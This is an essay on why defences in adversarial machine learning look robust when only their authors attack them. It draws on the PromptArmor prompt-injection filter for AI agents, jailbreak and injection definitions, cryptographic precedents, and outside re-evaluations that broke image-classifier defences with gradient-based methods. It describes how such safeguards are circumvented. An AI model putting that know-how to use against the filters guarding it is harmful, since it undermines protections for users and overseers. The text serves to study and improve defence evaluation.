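# Testing AI defences only against their authors' own attacks

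## What does it mean to test a defence against your own attack?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of AI systems under deliberate attack. Researchers in the field look for ways to make a model misbehave, and they build defences, which are changes to an AI system, or components around it, meant to make attacks fail. The people who design a defence are usually the first to test it. They pick or write the attacks, run them, and publish the share that succeeded. If that share is close to zero, they present the defence as robust.

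Shi, Zhu and colleagues followed this pattern in *PromptArmor* (July 2025). They wanted to protect AI agents, which are language models that act for a user through tools such as email or online banking. An agent reads whatever its tools return, and an attacker may have written some of it. They put a second language model in front of the agent as a filter and ask it whether each piece of incoming text contains planted instructions and, if so, which words they are. A small program then deletes those words and passes the rest to the agent.

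PromptArmor tested its filter on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 629 pairs, each combining an ordinary user task (in banking, travel, office work or chat) with an attacker's goal. The first test used four attacks that come with the benchmark, and counted a goal as reached if any of the four reached it. Without the filter, the attacks reached 54.53% of the goals. With GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or o4-mini as the filter, they reached between 0.00% and 0.47%. A harder test used AgentVigil, a program that generates new attack templates and improves them according to how often they work. Five of the people who designed PromptArmor had also designed AgentVigil. They ran it against agents with the filter in place, kept the five best templates, and measured a success rate of 0.34%. The paper concluded that PromptArmor "remains robust against strong adaptive attacks specifically crafted to evade it".

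That is not improper, and many teams never run the harder test. Still, 0.34% measures one filter against one attack program, and the same experiment gives some reason to doubt the program. The templates it produced against filtered agents reached only 36.99% of their goals on agents with no filter, while those it produced against unfiltered agents reached 70.48%. So the search against the filter ended in attacks that were mediocre even against agents with no filter. The 0.34% figure is consistent with two explanations. Any text forceful enough to divert the agent may also be plain enough for the filter to catch, which is what a defender hopes for. Or the program may have had so few successes to build on that its search stalled, and a cleverer attacker would have got further.

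Eight months later, an outside team tested seven defences, including PromptArmor, against its own attack, *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026). They found that no defence both withstood the attack and left the protected model useful. They used a small open model, Qwen3-4B, whereas Shi and colleagues had used GPT-4.1, so their result does not overturn the earlier figure, but it does make it hard to treat that figure as a general property of the filter.

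### The terms

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In the PromptArmor case, the attacker wants the agent to carry out a planted task, can write text into material that the agent will fetch, and cannot see inside the models. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) counts the threat model as part of the defence, because without one nobody can design an experiment that would prove the defence's claims wrong. An attack must also stay within the threat model to count as breaking the defence. If the designers of an image classifier promise protection against changes up to a certain size, fooling it with a larger change is informative but does not break the defence.

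A threat model includes the attacker's level of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, like anyone who downloads an open-weight model. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides black-box access into two kinds. Some services return the model's probabilities for each possible output, which an attacker can use to judge whether he is getting closer to a successful attack, while others return only the finished text.

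The cleanest definitions come from image classifiers, where an adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it. For example, changes too faint for a person to notice might make a classifier label a photograph of a stop sign as a speed limit. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a common rule for how slight the alteration must be: no pixel may change by more than 8/255 of its range. In general, *x′* is an adversarial example for the input *x* when the classifier *f* gets *x′* wrong and *D*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε, where *D* measures the size of the alteration and ε is the limit.

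Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may alter them within the limit. Carlini and colleagues write robustness as a worst-case loss. If each wrong label costs 1 and each correct label costs 0, their formula gives

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') \neq y\}\right]$$

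where *y* is the correct label. The maximum runs over every permitted alteration of every image, which is usually far too many to check, so a tester puts an attack in its place. The attack may overlook an alteration that fools the classifier, but it cannot invent one. A measured robust accuracy is therefore a ceiling. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly and the tester's attack spoils 30 of those. Robust accuracy on these images is then at most 60%, and a better attack can only lower it.

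Increasing the amount of ordinary testing does not remove the difficulty, because the formula concerns the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random.

The definitions are looser for language models. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce content its developer meant it to refuse, such as working instructions for a weapon. A prompt injection is a set of instructions, placed in material the model reads, such as a web page or email, that diverts it from its user's task. For instance, a user asks an agent to pay the latest bill, but someone has hidden an order for a different payment in the transaction history. Nasr and colleagues distinguish the two by whose intentions are violated: a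 user violates the developer's in a jailbreak, and a third party violates the user's in a prompt injection.

Researchers report an attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. The choice between the two matters a good deal. Yin and colleagues gave their attacker ten tries at each AgentDojo case against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. The attacker succeeded in 62% of individual tries, but it succeeded at least once in 78% of cases. The second figure matters more when an attacker can retry freely.

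Someone also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo checks the state of the simulated bank account or mailbox afterwards. For jailbreaks, researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that if a defence's designers build the same judge into the defence and block every answer it flags, the defence will score as perfectly safe by definition, however many harmful answers the judge misses. The test and the defence then share a blind spot, a weakness that neither detects because both rest on the same assumption. This can also happen, less visibly, when one team writes both the defence and the attack.

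### Adaptive or not, and built by whom

Readers of defence papers often run two questions together. Does the attack adapt to the defence? And who built the attack?

A static attack is fixed in advance, usually as part of a published set, and does not change in response to the defence. An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. Either kind may be author-built, meaning that the people who propose the defence designed or chose it, or may come from an independent attacker, a person or team that did not design the defence and gains nothing if it holds up. A reader can't tell from the claim "robust to adaptive attacks" whether the attacks were author-built or independent.

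| Arrangement | Does the attack adapt to the defence? | Who built it? |
|---|---|---|
| Published attack set | No, it is older than the defence | Usually outsiders wrote it; the defence's authors chose it |
| Generic attack algorithm | In part: it searches against the defended system, but nobody redesigned it for that system | Often outsiders wrote it; the authors run it and set its budget |
| Authors' own adaptive attack | Yes | The authors |
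| Independent attacker | Usually | People with no stake in the defence |
| Open contest | As far as the organisers give out details and feedback | Many outsiders |

Published attack sets are often written by independent people, but those people knew nothing about the defence being tested. Researchers who attack their own defence know everything about it but aren't independent. Readers can easily assume that a test was both independent and informed when it was only one of these, particularly when a paper reports the two kinds of test side by side.

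The label "adaptive" is most easily misapplied to generic algorithms. Nasr and colleagues complain that when designers of language-model defences go beyond published sets, they typically run an algorithm from earlier work unchanged, often with little computing power. Such an algorithm produces different attacks for different defences, since it searches against the defended system, but nobody has considered what would defeat this particular defence. Carlini and colleagues add that researchers tuned the existing algorithms on existing defences, so an algorithm may fail on a new one only because it needs adjusting. The AgentVigil test of PromptArmor belongs in this row of the table, or at best on its border. Shi and colleagues call the test adaptive, and AgentVigil did receive feedback from filtered agents, but they describe no change to it that would exploit how the filter works, such as the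 wording of its question or the step that deletes text.

Nasr and colleagues are an example of outside attackers. They attacked 12 recent defences, choosing for each the method they thought most likely to beat it, and also held an online contest with over 500 participants. They were not fully independent, since several of them work at Google DeepMind and one of the 12 defences was Google's Model Armor. Outsiders also have an interest in the result, because a successful break is publishable, so it is important to check that their breaks are genuine. Nasr and colleagues reviewed the attacks by hand to make sure that none merely exploited a weakness in the scoring.

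### Kerckhoffs and Schneier

Cryptographers had answers to both questions long before anyone attacked a neural network. On adaptation, the standard reference is Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer who published six rules for military ciphers in 1883. His second rule was that a cipher system must not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy obtains it. Only the key has to stay secret. Armies lose equipment and clerks take bribes, and a leaked design that thousands of people use is slow to replace, whereas a key is quick to change. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later shortened the rule to "the enemy knows the system".

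Carlini and colleagues apply the rule to machine learning. A tester should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, even if the attacker has only black-box access to the model. The defender may keep a small secret, provided that it is easy to replace and that nobody can extract it by querying the system. A defence may therefore draw fresh random noise for each input, as long as the attacker is allowed to know the noise's distribution. Adding the same secret random vector to every output breaks the rule, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the one received. A static attack set falls short of this standard because it simulates an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Carlini and colleagues regard surviving such a set as a bare minimum, and not as evidence that the defence will withstand later attacks.

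The usual reference on the question of who built the attack is a memo to amateur cipher designers that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) published in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. He wrote that anyone, from the most clueless beginner to the best in the field, "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break". It is hard to create one that nobody else can break after years of analysis, and the only way he saw to prove this was to have the best cryptographers spend those years analysing it.

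He still saw some value in self-testing. His own team had spent more than 1,000 hours attacking its cipher Twofish, including simplified versions of it, and he credited the cipher's strength to that analysis rather than to the design. He trusted the analysis because everyone on the team had experience breaking other people's ciphers. Even so, the team entered Twofish in the public competition for a new encryption standard, where outsiders could attack all 15 entries.

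The writer Cory Doctorow named the remark "Schneier's law" in 2004. In *Schneier's Law*, Schneier acknowledges that the idea is older. Charles Babbage, the designer of early computing machines, observed in 1864 that everyone even moderately acquainted with deciphering is convinced he can construct a cipher that nobody else can solve. David Kahn wrote much the same in his history *The Codebreakers*. Schneier says that Babbage and Kahn described the false belief that one can make an unbreakable cipher, while he describes people who fail to break their own cipher and wrongly treat that failure as evidence that it is unbreakable. He also extended the point from ciphers to security systems in general, which would include a filter on an AI agent. When a designer believes a system is secure, Schneier asks what else the designer has broken.

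People still deploy systems on the basis of this inference. Schneier (2015), in *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography*, cites the Open Smart Grid Protocol, whose designers used a home-made message authentication code. Two outside cryptographers, Philipp Jovanovic and Samuel Neves, recovered its key with 13 queries, or four with a more sophisticated version of the attack.

Hiring outside testers is not enough, because they too may stop early. Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, recalls a client with no cryptographic training who insisted on designing his own cipher. Schneier's firm broke the first version in a day. The client repaired it, and the firm broke the second version in two days and then the third. The firm failed to break the fourth in the 40 hours that the contract allowed, and the client was happy. Schneier thought the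 client was in a way worse off than before. Any competent cryptographer who looked at the first cipher would have seen that it was flawed. The flaws in the fourth, if any, were no longer obvious, and the client now had a written analysis to show to buyers.

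## How much does surviving the authors' attack show?

Schneier's client trusted his fourth cipher because a hired team had failed to break it. Whether a failed attack justifies such trust depends on how many attacks the tester left untried and how likely the attack was to find a flaw if there was one. Both are hard to know, but simple arithmetic shows roughly how much they matter.

### A minimum over attacks

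A defence is only as robust as its result against the best attack that the threat model permits. The earlier formula for robust accuracy takes the worst case over altered inputs. With $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of all permitted attacks, and *a*(*x*) for the altered input that attack *a* makes from *x*, the same quantity is a minimum over attacks:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbf{1}\{f(a(x)) = y\}\right]$$

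The expression in brackets is 1 if the classifier labels the input correctly under every attack, and 0 otherwise. A tester can run only some of the attacks in $\mathcal{A}$, so the measured figure is an upper bound on *R*. A measured attack success rate is a lower bound on the true rate.

Carlini and colleagues advise testers to take the best attack for each input and only then average. Suppose a tester has ten images and two attacks. Attack A fools the classifier on images 1 to 4, and attack B fools it on images 5 to 7. Accuracy is 60% under A and 70% under B, so a tester who averages first and then picks the stronger attack reports 60%. But a real attacker can use A on some images and B on others, which leaves at most images 8, 9 and 10 correctly classified, so robust accuracy is at most 30%. Carlini and colleagues add that in practice accuracy under the strongest single attack is often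 close to the per-input figure, so the correction may be small.

Using more test images does not show how a defence would fare against untried attacks. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) explains why. In ordinary machine learning, the average error on held-out data is an unbiased estimate of the true error, and more data makes it more precise. Error measured against one chosen attack is a downward-biased estimate of the worst-case error, and more data does not remove the bias. The paper calls the gap between the measured error and the worst-case error the defence's "obscurity" to that attack. A defence has high obscurity if it has many adversarial examples that the attack fails to find. Nobody can compute the gap exactly, since that would require the true worst case, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on it.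 For example, one defence that cleaned up images before classifying them kept 75% accuracy in a test like its designers' own and 0% against Uesato and colleagues' attack, so its obscurity to the weaker attack was at least 75 percentage points.

### Survival as evidence

A failed attack still counts for something. Let *r* be the probability, before the test, that the defence is robust, and let *m* be the probability that the attack misses a flaw when there is one. Assume that a robust defence always survives, which holds as long as the attacker stays within the threat model and the scoring doesn't count failed attacks as successes. Bayes' theorem then gives

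$$P(\text{robust} \mid \text{survived}) = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)\,m}$$

Suppose 10 of 100 new defences are robust, so that *r* = 0.1. An attack that misses half of the flawed defences (*m* = 0.5) breaks 45 of the 90 and leaves 55 survivors, of which 10, or 18%, are robust. If the attack misses 90% of the flawed defences (*m* = 0.9), 81 of them survive alongside the 10 robust ones. Then 11% of the survivors are robust, hardly more than the 10% before the attack.

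A second attack helps to the extent that it finds what the first one missed:

| Attacks survived (illustrative values) | Flawed defences still standing, out of 90 | Chance that a survivor is robust |
|---|---|---|
| One attack, *m* = 0.5 | 45 | 18% |
| One attack, *m* = 0.9 | 81 | 11% |
| Attack with *m* = 0.5, then another that independently misses half | 22.5 | 31% |
| Attack with *m* = 0.5, then another that misses 90% of what the first missed | 40.5 | 20% |

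In the last row, the two attacks mostly fail in the same cases. The second attack might look just as strong as the first if run alone, but it adds only two percentage points.

By the same arithmetic, survival multiplies the odds that a defence is robust by 1/*m*, whatever the odds were before. Raising the probability from 10% to 95% would require *m* to be below 0.6%. Eight attacks that each independently miss half of the flaws would be enough. But if 40% of flaws can't be found by any of the team's attacks, the probability will never rise from 10% to more than 22%, however many attacks the team runs.

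A low *r* such as 0.1 seems realistic. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) write in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* that researchers had proposed hundreds of defences for image classifiers and that only a handful had lived up to their claims. People who re-test defences probably pick the ones that look breakable, though, so this record may understate *r*. Even a reader who starts at 50% should end up at only 53% after learning that a defence survived an attack with *m* = 0.9.

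The labels "robust" and "flawed" are also less precise than the claims in most papers, which report a degree of robustness. It is more useful to take "robust" to mean that the reported figure is about right.

### How often do authors' attacks miss?

Since *m* matters so much, it would be good to measure it. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether the test would have detected adversarial examples if the model had any, which is easier to reason about than whether the model has any. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this experimentally by planting flaws in published defences and checking whether each defence's original attack could find them.

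An image classifier's earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and its last layer turns the features into a label. For each test image, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the earlier layers and replaced the last one. They made random alterations of the image, some well inside the permitted limit and some exactly at it, and trained the new last layer to put the two groups into different classes. The original image belongs to the inner group, so every alteration at the limit is an adversarial example for the modified network. They skipped images for which the new layer could not separate the groups perfectly. They then ran the defence's original attack on the modified network and recorded the share of images for which the attack found an adversarial example. They set the pass mark at 95% and ran a random search of similar size to check that the task wasn't trivially easy.

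The original attacks failed this test for 11 of 13 peer-reviewed defences. In the worst case, for a defence with a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, the attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of the images, although every image had one. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed an error in the evaluation code and let the attack run longer, it found the planted flaws every time, and the robust accuracy of the real defence dropped to 1% or less. Another defence used a detector to reject suspicious images, but its authors had tested it with an attack that ignored the detector. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector reduced its robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

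If the 96% miss rate in the worst case carried over to *m*, surviving that attack would raise confidence in the defence from 10% to 10.4%. But the test's miss rate is only a loose guide to *m*, because it is measured per image on an artificial flaw, while *m* is the chance of missing a real flaw in a whole defence. Four of the improved attacks failed the planted-flaw test even though they broke the real defences, so planted flaws can be harder to find than real ones. The test also passed two bad evaluations, one because the authors had given a sound attack the wrong labels to aim at, and the other because the planted flaws were so easy that random search found them more than 75% of the time. All 13 defences proved breakable, 11 of them before the experiment began, so 11 out of 13 is not an estimate of how often authors' attacks are too weak in general.

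Croce and Hein (2020) tested a broader sample in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They ran AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and counted a classifier as failing on an image if any of the four attacks fooled it. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The difference was usually modest, but for 13 models it was more than 10 percentage points.

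All of these defences had survived their authors' tests, or at least done well enough to be published. If an overstatement of more than 10 points counts as a flaw, the 13 models put the share of flawed survivors at about a quarter, well below the 82% that the formula gives for *r* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.5. A quarter is a minimum, however, because Croce and Hein did not adapt their attacks to any of the defences, and they recommend AutoAttack only as the least testing a new defence should undergo.

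### Why they miss

People in the field offer several explanations for why authors' attacks are weak, and the evidence behind them is uneven.

One possible explanation is that authors' attacks use too little computing power. Croce and Hein's results count against this as a general explanation for image classifiers, because AutoAttack used about as much computing power as the original evaluations had on average. They also found that the usual attack, which improves an altered image in steps of fixed size, stops making progress after a few steps, so the number of steps is a poor guide to its strength. It is less clear whether the explanation holds for language models. Nasr and colleagues criticise the small computing budgets used there, but their criticism doesn't separate the effect of a small budget from that of a badly chosen attack.

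Another explanation is a shared blind spot, where the defence and the attack rest on the same mistaken assumption. A defence can also survive without any such mistake. Designers try many variants of an idea and keep those that do well against the attack they have at hand. Some variants do well because they have fewer adversarial examples, and others because they happen to confuse that attack. The score is the same in both cases, so selection favours this second property, obscurity, as much as robustness. Uesato and colleagues proposed that many defences had come to look robust in this way. Their stronger attacks showed that several popular defences were highly obscure, which fits the hypothesis, but they did not observe how the designers chose those defences.

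Carlini and colleagues think that authors stop too early. After months of work on a defence, they write, it is easy to take a failed attack as good news, but that is when researchers need to try as hard as they can to break it. Attacks very often fail only because someone made a correctable error in applying them. Such an error is hard to notice, since a broken attack and a sound defence produce the same result. I find this account of researchers' psychology persuasive, and it fits the coding error that Zimmermann and colleagues found, but it is based on experience and argument rather than measurement.

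Incentives may also weaken authors' attacks on their own defences. A defence paper usually needs the defence to hold, so an author who finds a devastating attack usually has no paper to publish. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, adds that such papers claim a method withstands every attack their authors evaluated, and lose their value if someone breaks it later. Zhang's aim is to defend the people who build defences, who he thinks face a stricter standard than attackers do. He counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers in the bibliographies of 16 review articles, but these counts don't measure how hard any author tried to break a defence. Outside checks are also not very likely. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that one paper set out to re-test existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

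Researchers have found that authors' attacks miss flaws, and for image classifiers they have fairly good evidence that budget is not the main reason. The other possible explanations, which are shared assumptions, early stopping and incentives, remain conjecture. To test them, researchers would have to ask the same people to attack both their own defence and someone else's, and none of these studies did that.

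### Separate teams and the same mistakes

If authors have blind spots, a second team could help. How much it helps depends on whether its misses are independent of the first team's. Software engineers have studied a similar question in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote on the output. The reliability calculations for this method assumed that the programs fail independently.

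In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18, all from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. To be accepted, each program had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their output with that of a program they had good reason to trust.

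The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. Given their individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

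The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. About half of all the faults turned up in two or more programs, and in the preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

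Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They called the programming process casual, the task small and the testing inadequate, and said their own, more disciplined study had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA study had counted identical faults but never tested whether failures coincided. Quite different faults, in unrelated parts of two programs, can cause failures on the same input. They also cited a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, whose results also led to the rejection of independence. This is one side's account, but careless methods at Virginia and Irvine would not easily explain the NASA result. Butler and Finelli, writing from NASA, also called the independence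 assumption problematic in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

A second team can still help. According to the reply, single programs failed at an average rate of 0.0007, and groups of three with a majority vote failed at 0.00004, about 17 times less often. But if failures were independent, the published rates would imply about 0.000001 for groups of three, so the real groups failed nearly 40 times as often as independence would predict.

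Knight and Leveson studied programs, and they warned that their result might not extend even to other programs. Applying it to attackers is an analogy, but one of their remarks comes close to the case of authors testing their own defence. In a later study of eight programs, Leveson and a colleague found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind coincident failures. Knight and Leveson thought this made sense because test writers probably tend to make the same mistakes as programmers. If attackers resemble programmers in this respect, a second team's result belongs somewhere between the 20% and the 31% in the table above.

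### What a count of failed attempts can show

Authors often support a claim of robustness with the number of attempts that failed. If each of *n* independent attempts has the same probability *p* of success, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This equals 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n* (the "rule of three"), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 attempts without a success, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 1%, since at any higher rate there would be less than a 5% chance that all 300 failed.

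Kaur (2026) uses this kind of reasoning in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* to defend safety benchmarks against the charge that they are worthless. For failures that occur in one attempt in 100, 299 clean attempts are enough, so AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is more than large enough, but it is too small for rarer failures. If one request in 1,000 would succeed, a benchmark of 520 independent requests misses the weakness 59% of the time (*m* = 0.59).

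In PromptArmor's best result, no attack succeeded in any of AgentDojo's 629 cases. By the rule of three, that puts an upper bound of about 0.5% on the attack success rate. The rule assumes the cases are independent, but these all drew on the same four attacks.

The larger difficulty is that *p* depends as much on how the attempts are chosen as on the defence. Kaur points out that changing the procedure, the scoring or the threat model changes the measured rate even if the model stays the same. Three hundred failures therefore limit only how often further attempts of the same kind would succeed. Suppose a tester adds random noise to an image 300 times and the classifier is right every time. Another attacker might still fool it on the first run by using the network's gradients, which indicate how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying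 10,000 or more random alterations of each image, but as a check on the other attacks, which should succeed more often than noise does.

Attempts also aren't independent if the attacker learns from each failed one. Kaur thinks the most important open question about her results is how such attackers affect a defence's rare failures. Even an attacker who doesn't learn can get through by persisting. If 300 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be 1%, and at that rate 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

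A single well-aimed attack can therefore provide more evidence than a long list of prompts. Kaur gives an invented example of an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is safe go up ninefold. It would take about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure to raise the odds as much, if unsafe systems let through one prompt in 1,000 and safe ones let through one in 2,000. A campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems but also 85% of safe ones raises the odds by only 50% when it fails.

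## What happened when others attacked image-classifier defences?

Between 2017 and 2020, outside researchers attacked 32 published defences in three large re-evaluations, and broke or substantially weakened 30 of them. All but one protected image classifiers. The three studies aren't independent results, because Nicholas Carlini worked on all of them and David Wagner on the first two. The outside attacks kept succeeding even as more authors tested their own defences against adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) puts the share of defences tested this way at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

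### Projected gradient descent

Most of the attacks in this history, by authors and outsiders alike, are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker chooses a loss *L*(*x*, *y*), a number that grows as the classifier becomes less sure of the correct label *y*. The gradient of the loss shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss. The attack starts at a random point within the permitted limit and repeats the step

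$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_t} L(x_t, y))\big)$$

where α is the step size and *B* is the set of images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. The sign function keeps only the direction of the change, and the projection Proj pulls any pixel that has gone too far back to the limit. Suppose a pixel starts at 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, the limit is 8 and the step is 3. If the gradient is positive every time, the pixel goes to 103, then 106, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. The attack moves all pixels at once, usually for tens or hundreds of steps.

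Carlini and Wagner designed a common alternative, which sets no fixed limit on the size of the alteration and looks for the smallest one that fools the classifier. Both methods need a gradient that points towards a successful alteration and a loss that rises only when the attacker is getting closer to the goal. If either is missing, the attack fails even against a weak defence.

### Ten detectors, 2017

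By 2017 nobody had found a reliable way to classify adversarial examples correctly, so some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested the ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose any. Choosing papers by date left them little room to pick easy targets. They mainly used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

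They considered three attackers. One doesn't know that a detector exists. Another knows the detector completely, including its parameters. The third knows the type of detector and how its designers trained it, but has to train a copy and hope that attacks on the copy also work on the original.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than originally reported, even against the attacker who didn't know about them. One of the six, a second neural network that read the classifier's inner layers, had caught 99% of the adversarial examples from two simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary images. When they attacked the classifier and the detector together, they fooled both. The alterations had to be 34% larger than without the detector, but people still couldn't see them.

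Another detector relied on a statistical difference between natural and adversarial images. On MNIST, this difference came from how the makers of the data set had prepared the digits. Pixels at the border of a digit are almost always exactly zero, and the usual attacks left them slightly above zero. An attacker can avoid this by leaving those pixels unchanged, and the difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. The designers had mistaken a side effect of existing attacks for a general property of adversarial examples, and testing only with those attacks would not reveal the mistake.

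The hardest detector to beat ran the network about 30 times with random neurons switched off and flagged any image on which the predictions varied. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. A designer could have stopped there and reported that the defence had survived an adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner instead found that part of their attack's combined objective varied too much in size for the algorithm to balance it against the rest. They replaced that part with an average over many fixed versions of the randomised network, and the new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed alterations about five times larger than usual, though still invisible, and on MNIST the alterations were close to visible. Carlini and Wagner call this the only detector of the ten that they did not completely break.

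Five detectors added no robustness against the attacker with full knowledge, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. Seven of the ten had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them, and they found the inner-layer detector very difficult to train. Some of the rebuilt detectors may have been weaker than the originals. This casts more doubt on the detection rates than on the full-knowledge attacks, which would probably have worked on a better-trained version too.

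### Nine defences from one conference, 2018

After 2017, testing defences with iterative attacks such as PGD became standard, and some new defences seemed to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined all nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They kept to each paper's own threat model. If a defence used random numbers, the attacker knew only their distribution.

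Seven of the nine defences relied on what the attackers call obfuscated gradients. Their design left PGD without a useful gradient to follow, but adversarial examples still existed. The attackers partly broke one of the seven and, by their own description, completely broke the other six, though one of those six kept 9% accuracy.

Athalye and colleagues found three causes and a way around each. One cause is a step in the defence that has no usable gradient. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips a digit. Athalye and colleagues ran the real defence forwards, but replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, from the 50% that the designers had measured.

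Other defences use randomness, which makes the gradient unreliable. One randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers had attacked it with a small set of fixed resizing patterns and dismissed an attack over a larger set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws at each step, a method known as expectation over transformation. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

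The remaining cause is a long loop of computation, which makes gradients shrink to nothing or explode. PixelDefend, which "purifies" an image step by step before classification, fell from 46% accuracy to 9% once the attackers treated the purifying step as if it left the image unchanged. Defense-GAN, a similar defence tested on MNIST, was the one defence they only partly broke, and it kept 55% accuracy.

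Some of the designers' own results had shown signs of the problem. With additional training on adversarial examples, thermometer encoding scored 80% against its designers' white-box attack but only 67% against adversarial examples made for a different network. An attacker who can see the whole model should do better than one who can't, so this result suggests that the white-box attack was broken.

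One of the seven cases involved a detector that measured how far an image lay from its neighbours. Its designers had written an adaptive attack against it that never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack moved an image towards its current nearest neighbours, even though those neighbours changed as the image moved. They instead used an older attack that ignored the detector and made the classifier very confident in the wrong label. The detector passed 97% of the resulting images as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered ones.

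### Thirteen defences, 2020

Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues asked whether authors' adaptive attacks had solved the problem. They chose 13 defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Each defence had to illustrate a distinct idea, and they took only one when they expected two to fail in the same way. The sample wasn't random, but they reported every defence they had selected at the start, so they did not drop any that proved hard to break. All 13 were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, and one protected speech recognition. They reported that three of the 13 papers lacked an explicit analysis of adaptive attacks, which leaves ten whose authors had attempted one.

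The attacks circumvented all 13 defences, meaning that each defence did worse than its authors had claimed. Most did no better than an undefended model, but a few kept part of their accuracy. The table gives some of the results on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Weakness in the authors' attack | Robust accuracy, authors' attack | Robust accuracy, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse ensemble of networks | Steps too few and too small | 48.4% | 0% |
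| Error-correcting codes | Numerical errors spoiled the gradient | 57% | under 5% |
| ME-Net (drops random pixels and reconstructs the image) | Did not average over the randomness | 35% | 15% |
| Mixup inference (blends the input with other images) | Averaged the results of failed attacks | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Class-by-class detectors | Objective did not track success | 30% | 11% |

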